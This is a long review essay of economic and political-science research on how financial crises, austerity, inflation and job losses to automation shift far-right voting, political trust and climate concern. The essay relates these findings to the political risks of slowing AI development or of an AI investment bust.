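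Extremism might also slow growth, if investors are scared off when extreme parties do well. Brueckner and Gruener address this by using changes in the world oil price, which affect countries differently depending on how much oil they import. They still find an effect of growth on far-right support, and if anything a larger one. Rao, Raschky and Tombazos (2018), in *Political extremism and economic activity*, used world mineral prices for the same purpose and found that small changes in output per head had a large effect on the far-right vote.

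Brueckner and Gruener explain the difference between left and right with a theory about risk. A far-right party offers its supporters gains at the expense of some disfavoured group, but they might later end up in that group themselves. The faster incomes grow, the more they would then lose, so fast growth makes supporting the party less attractive. A far-left party predictably takes from the rich, so growth doesn't affect its appeal. The theory fits the survey results, but it assumes that voters have a lot of foresight. Brueckner and Gruener admit that it is hard to distinguish from the simpler idea that people punish governments for bad times, though that idea doesn't explain why angry voters would pass over the moderate opposition.

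These results seem to contradict Funke and colleagues on normal recessions. Much of the disagreement probably comes from timing. In surveys, far-right support rises within months of a downturn and then fades, with about 70% of any extra support remaining from one half-year to the next. Suppose a recession lowers growth by 4 percentage points for a year. By Brueckner and Gruener's estimates, far-right support is about a third of a percentage point higher at the end of that year. Two years after growth recovers, less than a tenth of a point remains. An election held then would show almost no effect, even though earlier surveys had shown a clear rise. After a financial crisis, the economy often stays weak for years, so extra support has time to build up and affect election results.

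The choice of scale also affects how large the result looks. A third of a percentage point is small in absolute terms, but it is about a fifth of the 1.6% that far-right parties had on average in these surveys. An earlier version of the paper, *Economic growth and the rise of political extremism*, concluded that extreme parties were unlikely to win majorities in rich countries unless growth fell extremely sharply.

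### The 1920s and 1930s

How long a slump lasted also mattered between the wars. In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013) studied 171 elections in 28 countries from 1919 to 1939. They looked at parties that wanted to replace the system of government, such as the Nazis in Germany and the Iron Guard in Romania. For brevity, they call the right-wing ones fascist, though not all strictly were.

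The average fascist vote rose from 1.2% at the last election before the Depression to 7.4% at its later peak. A few countries account for most of this rise, and in the median country the vote rose only from zero to 1.8%. Once other influences were accounted for, the fascist vote was reliably related to growth over the three, four or five years before an election, but not to growth over the previous year alone.

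The effect was moderate. Where fascists already had some voters, three-year growth about 13 percentage points lower was associated with a fascist vote about 1.75 points higher. In Germany, three-year growth fell from 18% in 1928 to −16% in 1932, which by this estimate would add 4.7 points to the fascist vote. The actual increase was about 40 points, so the depth of the slump alone explains little more than a tenth of it.

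Political history explains more of the difference between countries. After 1929, the fascist vote share rose by about 1.4 percentage points in countries that had been democracies before 1914 and by about 6 points in the others, even excluding Germany. Weak growth barely affected the fascist vote in the older democracies. The fascist share rose by about 8 points in countries that had lost the First World War, again excluding Germany, and by 2.5 points elsewhere.

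Electoral rules also affected how well fascists did. They won fewer votes where parties needed a larger share to enter parliament, although this result is weaker after accounting for differences between the early and late parts of the period. High thresholds also kept the votes they did win from turning into seats. Poor growth did more harm where fascists already sat in parliament, according to the researchers' summary on the economics site VoxEU.

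Their findings agree with the interwar row in Funke and colleagues' table, where normal recessions and severe slumps also helped the far right. Normal recessions stopped helping the far right after 1950. Older democracies and unemployment benefits may partly explain the change, though neither study tests this. Britain and the United States should be more resistant to far-right gains because they are old democracies with voting systems that disadvantage small parties. Many European Union members became democracies only after 1945 or 1989, use proportional voting and already have far-right parties in parliament, so they look more exposed.

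### Inflation and far-right gains without a recession

Radical parties have made some of their recent gains without a recession. Federle, Mohr and Schularick (2024), in *Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes*, cite three examples from 2024: the National Rally led France's national elections, Reform UK won 14% of the vote in Britain, and the Alternative for Germany took around 30% in state elections. They suspected that the jump in prices after the pandemic was the cause, and tested the idea on 365 elections in 18 countries between 1948 and 2023.

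Federle and colleagues measure how far inflation between elections exceeded economists' year-ahead forecasts. They count votes for far-right, far-left and populist parties together as the radical vote. Ten percentage points of unexpected inflation raised the radical vote by 1.7 percentage points, or about 15%. A financial crisis raised it by 1.6 points. Where real wages (wages after inflation) grew more slowly than usual for the country, ten points of unexpected inflation added 2.8 points to the radical vote. Where real wage growth kept up with its usual rate, the increase was 1.3 points, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

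Growth that fell short of forecasts also raised the radical vote, by about 0.24 points for each percentage point of shortfall, although this estimate is less certain. By that figure, a recession that left output 4 points below forecast would add about one point to the radical vote even without a banking crisis. That is more worrying than Funke and colleagues' result for normal recessions. An AI investment bust would probably be this kind of surprise, since forecasters would be expecting the spending to continue. A slowdown policy announced a year in advance would not count as a surprise by this measure, because forecasters would have time to allow for it, but it might still surprise voters.

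How a government responds to a recession could affect its chances of re-election as much as the recession itself. OPB's *Why high prices toppled Democrats* (2024) recounts how Democrats in the US Congress, who thought the government had done too little after the 2008 crisis, passed a $1.9 trillion rescue package in 2021. Employers added millions of jobs, but the spending may also have pushed up prices, and in 2024 people angry about prices voted the Democrats out. A government that spent heavily to soften an AI bust would run the same risk.

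Even so, economic surprises explain only part of what has happened since 2021. Federle told the newspaper Daily Sabah, in *Radical parties gain boost amid Germany's high inflation*, that unexpected inflation and weak growth had probably added about two points to support for Germany's radical parties, which is small compared with 30% in state elections. Dorn, Gstrein and Neumeier (2024) review research on populism and list other possible causes, including a cultural backlash and social media. The news site The Insider links a wave of right-wing populism in 2015 to that year's migration crisis.

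These causes can also work together. A study of western European elections between 1970 and 2000 by the political scientist Matt Golder, cited by Bruegel, found that unemployment raised the right-wing populist vote only where there were many immigrants. Personal hardship also explains only part of far-right support. The polling company Gallup found that far-right supporters were more likely to have gone without food or shelter at times than supporters of the far left or centre right. But the share who had done so ranged from 10% to 30% across the political spectrum, so most far-right supporters had not.

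### From votes to AI rules

Tests using oil and mineral prices make it fairly safe to conclude that weak growth causes some far-right support, and not just the reverse. For the interwar years, de Bromhead and colleagues note that their result holds when they use the previous year's growth, and that nobody has blamed the worldwide Depression on investors who foresaw its political results. There is no comparable test for financial crises. A weak or divided government may fail to control its banks, in which case that weakness would partly cause both the crisis and the political fragmentation that follows.

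The totals also overstate the number of separate crises. Funke and colleagues list 27 financial recessions since 1950, but 15 of them began in 2007 or 2008 and another nine between 1987 and 1992. Countries hit by the same crisis are not independent tests. If something else, such as immigration or social media, was helping the far right across Europe after 2008, the method could attribute its effect to the crisis. Funke and colleagues report that the far-right result holds when they leave out the Great Depression and the 2007–08 crisis, which is reassuring, but that leaves only 12 postwar cases.

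Federle and colleagues' figure for financial crises is useful because it accounts for changes that affected all countries in the same year. Their 1.6 points is about 14% of the radical vote, roughly half the 30% in *Going to Extremes*. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of parties, but 30% is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

None of these studies measures regulation. Funke and colleagues expect fragmented parliaments to make it harder to deal with a crisis, but they don't count laws passed or judge their quality. A far-right party with 7.8% of the vote usually can't block anything. Its growth matters mainly when other parties refuse to govern with it, because they must then form a majority from the remaining seats. If seats match votes, growth from 6% to 7.8% raises the share of the remaining seats they need from 53% to 54%.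 Growth from 25% to 32.5% raises it from 67% to 74%, which could mean bringing in an extra party with its own demands.

Whether that extra party would delay an AI law depends on its views on AI, and no one has classified these parties by those views. The danger to international agreements is clearer, because the parties that gain most after financial crises are nationalist and many campaign against the European Union. They would probably campaign against a treaty that let foreign inspectors into their country's data centres too.

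## Evidence from austerity, bank failures and job losses within countries

Countries that suffer a banking collapse differ from other countries in many other ways. Towns within one country vote on the same day, under the same rules, and choose among mostly the same parties, so there are fewer other explanations when towns that lost a bank or much of their welfare income vote differently from the rest.

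Researchers usually use a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the vote in hard-hit places and subtracts the change over the same period in places that were not hit. The result is the effect of the shock, provided the vote would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. Researchers check this assumption by comparing the two groups' voting trends in earlier elections.

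### The failure of Danatbank

In July 1931 Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, collapsed after a textile firm that owed it a great deal went bankrupt. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, by Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, compares 209 German cities by their ties to the bank. It counts a city as exposed if Danatbank had a branch there or if the bank's clients held an above-average share of local companies' assets. Nearly half were exposed.

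Between the elections of September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi vote share in these cities rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points. It rose by roughly 18.5 points in exposed cities and 16.1 in the others, a gap of 2.4 points. The gap is 2.9 points between cities in the same province, after adjusting for size, religion and class. No such gap appeared in any election before the bank failed, even in 1930, when the Depression had already begun. Danatbank's clients were also no deeper in debt than those of the other big banks. The bank's failure therefore likely caused the gap.

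If exposure to Danatbank raised the Nazi vote by 2.9 points in the 46% of cities that were exposed, it added about 1.3 points to the average city's Nazi vote, less than a tenth of the rise. But this excludes any effect the crisis had on Germany as a whole. A run on the banks followed Danatbank's collapse, and banks closed nationwide. People in cities without a Danatbank branch read the same newspapers and couldn't withdraw their savings either.

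The extra Nazi votes do not seem to have come mainly from lost income. Incomes fell by 14.4% in the average city and by about 7.8 percentage points more in cities exposed to the bank, but Doerr and colleagues estimate that the income loss accounts for at most a tenth of the bank's effect on the vote. That estimate is probably too low, because the income data compare 1928 with 1934, after Hitler had taken power, and such a rough measure understates the role of income.

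Comparing Danatbank with Dresdner Bank provides better evidence. Dresdner Bank failed in the same crisis and reduced incomes in its cities by about as much, but Doerr and colleagues found no similar surge in Nazi votes there. Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was a prominent Jewish banker, and Nazi newspapers blamed him for the whole crisis. Exposure to Danatbank added 6 points to the Nazi vote in cities where anti-Semitic parties had won votes before the First World War, and 1.9 points in other cities. Dividing the cities by whether they had ever had a pogrom gives almost the same two figures.

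Two equally damaging bank failures had very different political effects, depending on whom people were ready to blame. In Germany, much of the anger at a failed bank turned against a minority that had not caused the crisis, and against democracy. An AI investment bust would also give people famous executives to blame, but anger at them might not lead to stricter rules for their companies.

### Brüning's cuts

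While the banks were failing, the German chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, cut public spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021) studied how these measures affected the vote in four elections from 1930 to 1933, using spending figures for 98 cities and tax figures for about a thousand districts.

A city in deeper trouble would cut more and might also vote Nazi for other reasons, so comparing cities by how much they cut could mislead. The study therefore uses the money that cities received from the national government. A city that had relied heavily on these transfers in 1929 lost more when Brüning reduced them, whatever its own council wanted. A separate test compares neighbouring districts on either side of a state border, which had similar economies but different state budgets.

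The results were similar. For each additional standard deviation of austerity (a standard deviation measures how far places typically are from the average), the Nazi vote was higher by a quarter to a half of a standard deviation. Cuts to health and welfare mattered most. Where health spending fell more, death rates and the Nazi vote both rose more.

The evidence on taxes is weaker. Higher taxes on wages had almost no relation to the Nazi vote in the two elections of 1932. The relation appears only in comparisons with the March 1933 election, which was held amid Nazi violence and intimidation.

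Unemployed Germans tended to turn to the Communists. Austerity seems to have pushed slightly better-off people towards the Nazis, especially in small towns and among the self-employed, who had more to lose from higher taxes and worse services.

Austerity and bank failures happened together, so each study's estimate might include some of the other's effect. Doerr and colleagues say they rule out austerity by comparing cities within the same state or province, since states carried it out. But Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that spending cuts varied between cities in the same state, and that this variation was related to the Nazi vote. Adding the two effects together could therefore count some votes twice.

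After Brüning's fall in 1932, his successor began to ease the cuts, and the Nazi vote share dropped from 37.3% in July to 33.1% in November. This fits the argument that austerity had helped the party, but the economy was also starting to recover, and the Allies had just effectively cancelled Germany's war reparations.

### Welfare cuts in Britain

Austerity can have political effects in a stable democracy too. Britain's debt rose from 36% of GDP to 60% in the three years after the financial crisis. The government elected in 2010 set out to reduce the deficit, partly by cutting welfare. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, Fetzer (2018) examined how austerity affected support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union.

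Fetzer used estimates of what the welfare reforms would cost per working-age adult in about 380 districts. The loss averaged £447 a year, ranging from £177 in the City of London to £914 in Blackpool, a seaside town with many people on benefits. The UKIP vote in local elections followed similar trends in hard-hit and lightly hit districts until the cuts began, after which the trends diverged. The average cut added about 3.6 percentage points to UKIP's share in the 2014 European elections. It added 11.6 points in the 2015 local elections, but that figure is inflated because UKIP was fielding more candidates and Fetzer counts its vote as zero wherever it had none.

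The poorest districts lost the most from the cuts because more people there claimed benefits. Anything else that pushed poor districts towards UKIP after 2010, such as the decline of the high street, could therefore look like an effect of the cuts. To address this, Fetzer also followed individual people, using a survey that returned to about 40,000 households between 2009 and 2015. This let him compare people who lived in the same district at the same time, only some of whom had lost benefits.

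One of the cuts, the "bedroom tax", reduced housing benefit by 14% for social housing tenants with one spare bedroom and by 25% for those with two or more. After it took effect, affected tenants fell behind on rent more often and moved towards UKIP. Fetzer also reports that people who lost benefits became more likely to say that public officials did not care and that they had no say in what the government did. The cuts therefore reduced trust as well as changing votes. Because these effects appeared among the people who lost money, they are the strongest evidence that austerity itself was a cause.

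Fetzer's larger claim, that Britain might have voted to stay in the EU without austerity, is less secure. It is plausible because Leave won by only 3.8 points and would have lost if about two voters in every hundred had switched, but nobody has measured how many votes austerity shifted. Fetzer infers the shift from support for UKIP. Districts where UKIP did one point better in local elections had a Leave vote about 0.8 points higher, so Fetzer converts the 11.6-point gain for UKIP into 9.5 points for Leave. But many of the people whom the cuts drove to UKIP may already have wanted to leave the EU. Fetzer called the link between austerity and UKIP support causal in the working paper, but "a significant association" in the abstract of the published version from 2019.

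### The same pattern across European regions

Germany in the 1930s and Britain in the 2010s could be unusual. *The Political Costs of Austerity* (Gabriel, Klein and Pessoa, 2023) covers more than 200 elections in regions of several European countries. Like Galofré-Vilà and colleagues, Gabriel, Klein and Pessoa used the fact that a national cut hits some regions harder than others. When a region's public spending fell by 1%, extreme parties' vote share rose by about 3 percentage points. Turnout also fell, and votes spread across more parties.

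The direction of that effect is more believable than its size, which is too large to hold for big cuts. Council spending per person in Britain fell by 23% between 2010 and 2015. If each 1% cut added 3 percentage points to extreme parties' share of the vote, they would have gained about 70 points.

Gabriel and colleagues also compared recessions with and without austerity. Extreme parties gained considerably more in recessions with austerity, and distrust of politics also rose more. This is the most direct evidence here on whether the government's response matters in addition to the recession itself.

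Baccini and a co-author studied European budget cuts since the 1990s and found that austerity helped populist parties in regions with many low-skilled, manufacturing or routine jobs, but had little effect elsewhere.

### Job losses without a recession

People can lose their jobs or prospects while the overall economy grows. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in western Europe as factory robots spread.

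Current jobs alone don't show who has been exposed to robots, since a machinist who lost a factory job to a robot and now drives a van would count as unexposed. The researchers therefore estimated which occupations a person with the same characteristics would probably have had before robots were introduced. They combined this with how easily each occupation can be automated and how fast the person's country was installing robots. People who were more exposed by this measure supported the radical right more, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to immigration, worries about status and exposure to foreign trade.

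In an earlier version of their work, Anelli and colleagues found that exposure to robots also lowered people's satisfaction with their government and with democracy. To check that national politics was not driving both robot adoption and voting, they predicted each country's robot adoption from the pace of adoption in other countries.

If AI displaces office workers as robots displaced factory workers, it could have the same political effect even without a downturn. That weakens the recession argument against a policy of slowing AI. Such a policy might cost jobs by reducing investment, but it might also save jobs, or at least delay their loss, by giving people and firms more time to adapt. An estimate of the political damage from the jobs it costs should subtract the damage avoided by saving or prolonging others.

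The evidence on robots may not fully apply to AI, because many of the office workers most exposed to AI have degrees, and graduates have been less drawn to the radical right than factory workers have. These office workers might turn to the left, or demand protection from AI in particular. Stanig told PsyPost (*Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*) that he suspected the decline of trade unions partly explained why distressed workers had moved right. If so, whether displaced office workers move left or right could depend on who organises them.

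A government can better afford to help people who lose their jobs when automation raises output than it can in a recession. Colantone told Bocconi University that firms adopting robots are successful and so produce wealth that could, in principle, pay for redistribution. If AI job losses came during a boom, a government could tax the companies that were gaining, but after an AI investment bust it might face some of the same job losses with much less to tax.

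### How much of populism this explains

The political scientist Yotam Margalit thinks economists have made too much of results like these. In *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (2019), he argues that economic insecurity explains only a modest share of the populist vote, and that researchers often confuse changing the outcome of a vote with explaining most of the support for the winning side. An economic shock that moves 2% of voters can decide a close referendum, but it does little to explain why the rest of the winning side voted as they did. Many of them had never suffered the shock and were concerned about immigration or social change.

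The measured effects of bank failure and austerity explain only part of these parties' support. The local effect of Danatbank's failure was less than a tenth of the Nazi gain. Austerity may have added 3.6 points to UKIP's vote in 2014, but the party won 26.6% that year and had already won 15.6% in 2004, before the financial crisis.

Scheiring, Serrano-Alarcón and colleagues (2024) put the share somewhat higher in *The Populist Backlash Against Globalization*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They found 36 studies designed to test whether economic insecurity causes populism. All of them concluded that it does, and a recurring estimate was that it explained about a third of recent surges in the populist vote. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones. The link remained after they corrected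 for this, but the agreement among the 36 studies is weaker evidence because studies that found no effect may not have been published.

A third is a substantial share, though some might call it modest. Margalit's objection matters more to someone hoping to protect AI policy from populism by avoiding recessions, since most of the populist vote would still be there, than to someone deciding whether to risk a recession. That decision requires knowing how much one more recession would add to the populist vote, and even a small addition can matter a great deal where a government's majority is already thin.

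In the German cities, a bank failure had three times as much effect on the Nazi vote where anti-Semitism had a long history. The extra vote depended on both economic and cultural causes, so it makes little sense to divide it into a percentage for each. The figures of a tenth and a third don't capture this overlap well.

### Whether a better response is affordable

If spending cuts and bank failures cause much of the political damage from a downturn, a government that can't prevent the downturn can still limit the damage by rescuing depositors, continuing to pay benefits and delaying cuts. Spending cuts might also help explain why the far right gains more after financial crises than after normal recessions, since banking collapses tend to leave governments with debts that they then try to reduce.

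The evidence supports this, since districts with deeper cuts moved further towards extreme parties. But comparing districts leaves a large gap, because it can't show what would have happened if the whole country had borrowed more instead. Heavier borrowing might have frightened off lenders or caused unexpected inflation, which Federle and colleagues found also helps radical parties, and the whole country would have felt the effects. So a government's response matters a great deal, but the evidence doesn't show that any government could have avoided the political damage by spending more.

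Some earlier studies that Fetzer cites found no political damage from austerity. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Heimberger and Matzner estimate in *Austerity erodes the governments that impose it* that a government that cuts its deficit during a slump loses about 2.1 points of approval for each 1% of GDP it saves, so a package worth 3% of GDP would lower approval by about 6 points. In an upswing the loss is too small to detect. Waiting for an upswing doesn't always prevent a backlash, though. Most of the British welfare cuts took effect in 2013, when the economy was growing again, and those who lost benefits still moved towards UKIP.

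Germany could not easily delay spending cuts in 1931, because its national, state and city governments could no longer borrow abroad and its central bank was short of reserves. But Chancellor Brüning made the cuts partly by choice, hoping that visible suffering would persuade the Allies to end reparations. The United States, whose depression was about as severe, responded with the New Deal instead.

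In 2026 the rich democracies are in a much worse fiscal position than before the last financial crisis. British public debt is now well over 90% of GDP, compared with 36% before that crisis, and US federal debt held by the public is about 100% of GDP. Even so, interest is not the main obstacle to a rescue. If a government borrows an extra 5% of GDP at 4% interest to get through a downturn, the interest costs 0.2% of GDP a year, which almost any rich country can afford.

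Lenders could lose confidence and demand a higher interest rate on everything the government borrows. With debt at 100% of GDP, one extra percentage point of interest eventually costs 1% of GDP a year, five times as much as the rescue. With debt at 36%, it would have cost about a third of a percent of GDP. Lenders to the British government reacted similarly in September 2022, when it announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and the Bank of England had to step in to calm the bond market.

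Most rich governments could probably afford a better response than Brüning's austerity, but with less margin for error than they had in 2008. An AI investment bust would strain their budgets by reducing tax revenue from share gains just as companies and lenders asked for help. A policy to slow AI development would be easier to plan for, since before lenders had any reason to worry, the government could set aside money for the workers and regions likely to be hurt.

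Cutting spending too fast also saves less than it seems to. Fetzer estimates that each pound cut from welfare reduced local output by about £2.50. If the state collects about a third of output in taxes, it would lose more than 80p of revenue for every pound it cut. The effect across a whole country could well be smaller, because a central bank can lower interest rates to offset national cuts but not cuts in a single town such as Blackpool.

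A government that has to save money still has some choice about how to do it. The bedroom tax was expected to save about £11 a year per working-age adult, out of a total of £447, yet it affected some 660,000 households and turned many of them against the government. Taking child benefit away from better-off families had no such clear effect on the UKIP vote. Heimberger and Matzner likewise found that spending cuts alone reduced governments' approval more than packages that also raised taxes, particularly when the taxes fell on people who could afford them. Brüning raised taxes too, but his increases were proportionally steepest for people on lower incomes.

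Few voters depend on AI testing institutes or regulators, so a finance minister who protects welfare payments to keep voters calm may cut these agencies' budgets instead. Protecting welfare, the choice that best preserves public acceptance of AI rules, could therefore leave fewer people to enforce them.

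## Surveys of trust in government and of concern about long-run risks

Surveys are a better guide than election results to whether people will put up with an AI law once it has passed, including people who voted against the government that passed it. Surveys directly measure political trust (confidence in government, parliament or parties) and concern about dangers that may be decades away, whereas election results show only which parties people choose after a shock.

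### Trust when unemployment rises

Trust in government usually falls during economic downturns. In *Trust in Public Institutions over the Business Cycle*, the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2011) found in American polls going back to the 1970s that confidence in institutions tended to fall when unemployment rose. After the 2008 crisis, confidence in governments and banks fell most in the countries where unemployment had risen most. But when they compared American states, a state's own unemployment had a much smaller effect on confidence.

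This is probably because people in every state are judging the same federal government, and they judge it by news about the national economy. Comparing places within one country misses whatever affects them all, as it did with the German cities in 1931.

European data show the same problem. *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (Algan, Guriev and colleagues, 2017) uses the European Social Survey, which asks people in most European countries about trust every two years. The paper follows 184 regions in 24 countries between 2000 and 2014 and relates changes in each region's trust to changes in its unemployment. The table applies its estimates to a rise in unemployment of 5 percentage points, about what the United States had in the recession after 2007. The left-hand figures compare regions across Europe. The right-hand figures allow for separate trends in the north, south, east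 and centre, so they mostly compare regions within the same part of Europe. An asterisk marks an estimate too uncertain to rule out no change.

| Percentage-point change when unemployment rises by 5 points | Across Europe | Within the same part of Europe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with democracy | −4.7 | −2.7 |
| Trust in the national parliament | −3.4 | −1.5 |
| Trust in politicians | −2.9 | −1.5 |
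| Trust in the legal system | −2.2 | −0.6* |
| Trust in the European Parliament | −1.7 | −0.3* |
| Trust in other people | −0.9 | −0.5* |
| Trust in the police | −0.2* | 0.6* |
| Trust in the United Nations | −0.1* | 0.2* |

A severe recession therefore goes with a loss of between 1.5 and 3.4 points of trust in parliament. That loss is real but modest, given that the standard deviation of political trust in these data is 11 points. When Algan and colleagues compared only regions of the same country in the same year, the effects became much smaller and noisier, as with the American states. For a recession that hits a whole country, the larger figures are probably the better guide.

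To check that distrust was not causing the unemployment, Algan and colleagues used the size of each region's construction industry before the crisis. Regions that had built a lot of houses lost more jobs when the housing boom ended, whatever their politics. Using only the unemployment predicted by construction, they found similar effects on trust. They also found that each extra percentage point of unemployment added 2 to 4 points to the vote for anti-establishment parties, including far-right, radical-left, populist and Eurosceptic parties. Corruption, education and immigration did not seem to explain the result.

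That effect may be overestimated, though. When Algan and colleagues applied the same method to the Brexit referendum, they estimated that each extra percentage point of unemployment added 12 to 17 points to the Leave vote. Unemployment in the average British district was 2 points higher after the crisis than before, so it would have added at least 24 points to Leave, which is hard to believe. Districts with many builders probably leaned towards Leave for other reasons too, which would inflate the estimate. The European estimates may be inflated in the same way, but by less.

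The link between unemployment and political distrust was stronger among people without degrees. Older people lost more trust than younger ones, even though the young had lost more jobs. People seem to react to conditions around them, not only to their own job losses.

### Which institutions lose trust

Trust in the police and the United Nations held up when unemployment rose. Trust in the European Parliament fell, and VoxEU reports that trust in national parliaments fell even further in the crisis countries. People seem to have blamed the institutions they thought were running the economy, which did not include the UN, and trusted them less as a result.

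An ordinary recession would therefore probably not damage an international AI body's reputation. The body would be in a worse position if it had ordered a slowdown that people blamed for the recession.

The same divide between politicians and other public bodies appears over a much longer period. Viktor Valgarðsson and his co-authors (2025) combined 3,377 surveys from 143 countries, conducted between 1958 and 2019 with more than five million respondents in total. *Study Shows A Decline In Trust In Democracy Globally*, a summary of their work, reports that trust in parliaments, governments and parties has been falling in democracies, while trust in the police, the civil service and the legal system has held steady or grown. Trust in parliaments fell by about nine percentage points between 1990 and 2019.

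That decline doesn't follow the economy closely. It continued through long booms as well as recessions, while most of these countries became much richer. In an article about their research, republished by NZCity, Valgarðsson and his co-authors list Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland as countries where political trust has been rising. Norway and Sweden both had banking crises around 1990. The researchers say their findings don't explain why trust has fallen elsewhere. One co-author, Will Jennings, suggested in the University of Southampton's *Democracy in crisis* (2025) that if citizens distrust how democratic politics works in practice, perhaps the politics should change.

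Still, Algan and colleagues' estimates imply that a severe recession lowers trust in parliament by as much as 5 to 11 years of the long-run decline, which averages about 0.3 points a year (nine points in 29 years). This comparison is rough because the two sets of surveys measure trust differently.

Trust in AI governance depends largely on which institution people have in mind. An AI testing body or regulator is closer to the civil service than to parliament, so it may keep the public's confidence after politicians have lost it.

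### Whether trust comes back

If trust recovers with the economy, a downturn would weaken governments for only a few years. The American evidence that it does is mixed. In polls collected by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who trust the government in Washington to do what is right most of the time rose from about 20% in 1994 to about 40% in 2000, during a long boom. But it stayed at about 20% from 2009 to 2020, during the longest US expansion on record, even as unemployment fell from 10% to 3.5%.

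Trust in government fell far more in southern Europe than unemployment can explain. *Europeans have lost faith in their governments and institutions*, an article by researchers who studied the euro crisis, reports that 40% to 50% of people in the debtor countries trusted their national governments before the crisis, but less than 17% did in November 2015. In creditor countries, more than half still did. Unemployment in Greece and Spain rose by nearly 20 percentage points at its worst. At the rates in the table, a rise of that size would lower trust by roughly 6 to 13 points, but trust fell by at least 23. The rest of the fall may have come from spending cuts, or from people seeing their elected governments take orders from creditors.

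The best-known evidence that the damage lasts comes from Russia and concerns trust in other people, not in government. Ananyev and Guriev studied the crisis of 2009, when Russian output fell by 8%, in *Crisis and Trust* (2015). Output fell by 20% in the worst-hit quarter of regions and grew by 1% in the best quarter, largely because Soviet planners had developed oil and machinery industries in some regions and food industries in others. Ananyev and Guriev used this pattern to predict how much income each region would lose. A 10% loss of income lowered the share of people who said most people can be trusted by 5 percentage points.

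Across Russia, that share fell from 34% in 2008 to 19% in 2009. An 8% fall in output should have lowered it by only about 4 points, so most of the drop must have had another cause. It might be a national mood that doesn't show up in comparisons between regions.

Ananyev and Guriev surveyed the same regions again in April 2014, more than two years after output had recovered. Trust was 1.5 points above its old level in regions where it had fallen only moderately, but still 10 points below in regions where it had fallen a lot. They conclude that large shocks to trust may be long-lasting, and that governments should support incomes in the regions likely to be hit hardest.

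But some of that 10-point gap may be chance, because a survey of one region is a noisy measure. If the 2008 survey happened to reach unusually trusting people in a region, that region would seem to lose a lot of trust by 2009 and never recover it in later surveys, even if its people had not changed. The opposite error would make other regions seem to recover and overshoot. Sorting regions by how far their measured trust fell picks out these cases. The result is still useful, but 10 points is probably too high. In Europe, where Algan and colleagues asked similar questions, unemployment had only a weak effect on trust in other people.

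Trust in national governments has changed little since 2021, according to the newest figures. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) covers 33 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, surveyed mainly in late 2025. On average, 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had little or none. In the countries that took part every time, the share with high or moderately high trust fell from 43.2% in 2021 to 40.8% in 2023, then rose to 42.7% in 2025. The dip coincided with the surge in inflation after the pandemic and the end of the goodwill that many governments had enjoyed during it.

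Trust can also fall while an economy is growing. ot.gr (2026), a Greek business site, reports that trust in the Greek government dropped from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, while the economy grew by about 2% a year and unemployment fell. Anger over the government's handling of a rail crash that killed 57 people seems a likelier cause than the economy. Huge crowds protested over it in early 2025.

The United States did not take part in the OECD survey, but the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports how Americans answered the same question in spring 2026. Only 27% trusted the federal government, which would put the country 31st out of 39. An AI investment bust would thus start in a country where trust is already low, so some of the damage that people fear from a recession has already happened without one.

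Trust also depends on whether people think they have a say. In the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), 31% of people said that people like them have a say in what the government does, and these people were much more likely to trust it. This fits Fetzer's finding that people in Britain who lost benefits became more likely to report having no say.

### Concern about climate change after 2008

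People could trust their government and still not want it to spend money or give up growth to prevent a distant disaster. Climate change is the closest precedent, because experts warn about it, many people haven't felt its effects, and reducing it requires sacrifices now.

American belief in it dropped sharply during the last financial crisis. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, the share of Americans who thought that global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in early 2010. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen (2011), in *Business Cycle Effects on Concern about Climate Change*, looked for a link with unemployment in three kinds of data:

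- When a state's unemployment rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment".
- In national surveys, people in states with rising unemployment were less likely to think that global warming was happening, and less likely to support American policies against it.
- In California, fewer people named the environment as the most important issue in counties where unemployment rose.

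Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal (2012), in *Declining public concern about climate change*, reached a similar conclusion from more than thirty years of polls. They considered other explanations, such as the weather, biased media coverage and growing partisanship, and argued that none fitted the timing of the sudden fall in concern. They also found support in European data, which matters because European parties were not fighting over climate science as American parties were. They predicted that concern would rebound, but only once the job market improved.

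Later polls support them only loosely. Gallup asks Americans every March how much they worry about global warming. The share who worried a great deal or a fair amount fell from 66% in 2008 to 51% in 2011, while unemployment rose from 5% to 9%. By 2015 unemployment was back near 5%, but only 55% were worried. The share jumped to 64% the following year, when unemployment had barely changed. The timing of that rebound is consistent with something other than jobs driving it.

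### Interviewing the same people twice

Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz (2017) tested the economic explanation differently in *Public opinion on climate change*. They used a panel survey, as Fetzer did in Britain. The survey covered the same 1,043 Americans in 2008 and again in 2011, so they could see whether people who had lost income, or whose local economy had worsened, had changed their minds about climate change.

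Mildenberger and Leiserowitz found no visible link between people's own finances or local economic conditions and declines in their belief in climate change or the priority they gave climate policy. The declines were instead associated with political cues. Republican politicians turned against climate action during the fight over a climate bill that failed in the Senate in 2010, and some of their voters followed.

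A state's average opinion may change between two ordinary surveys because the second sample contains different sorts of people. A panel avoids this problem, except when people drop out, because it interviews the same people each time. It is also much better than national polls at separating the effects of the recession from those of the politics of the time. Both affected the whole country at once, but a panel can compare people who lost their jobs with people who didn't.

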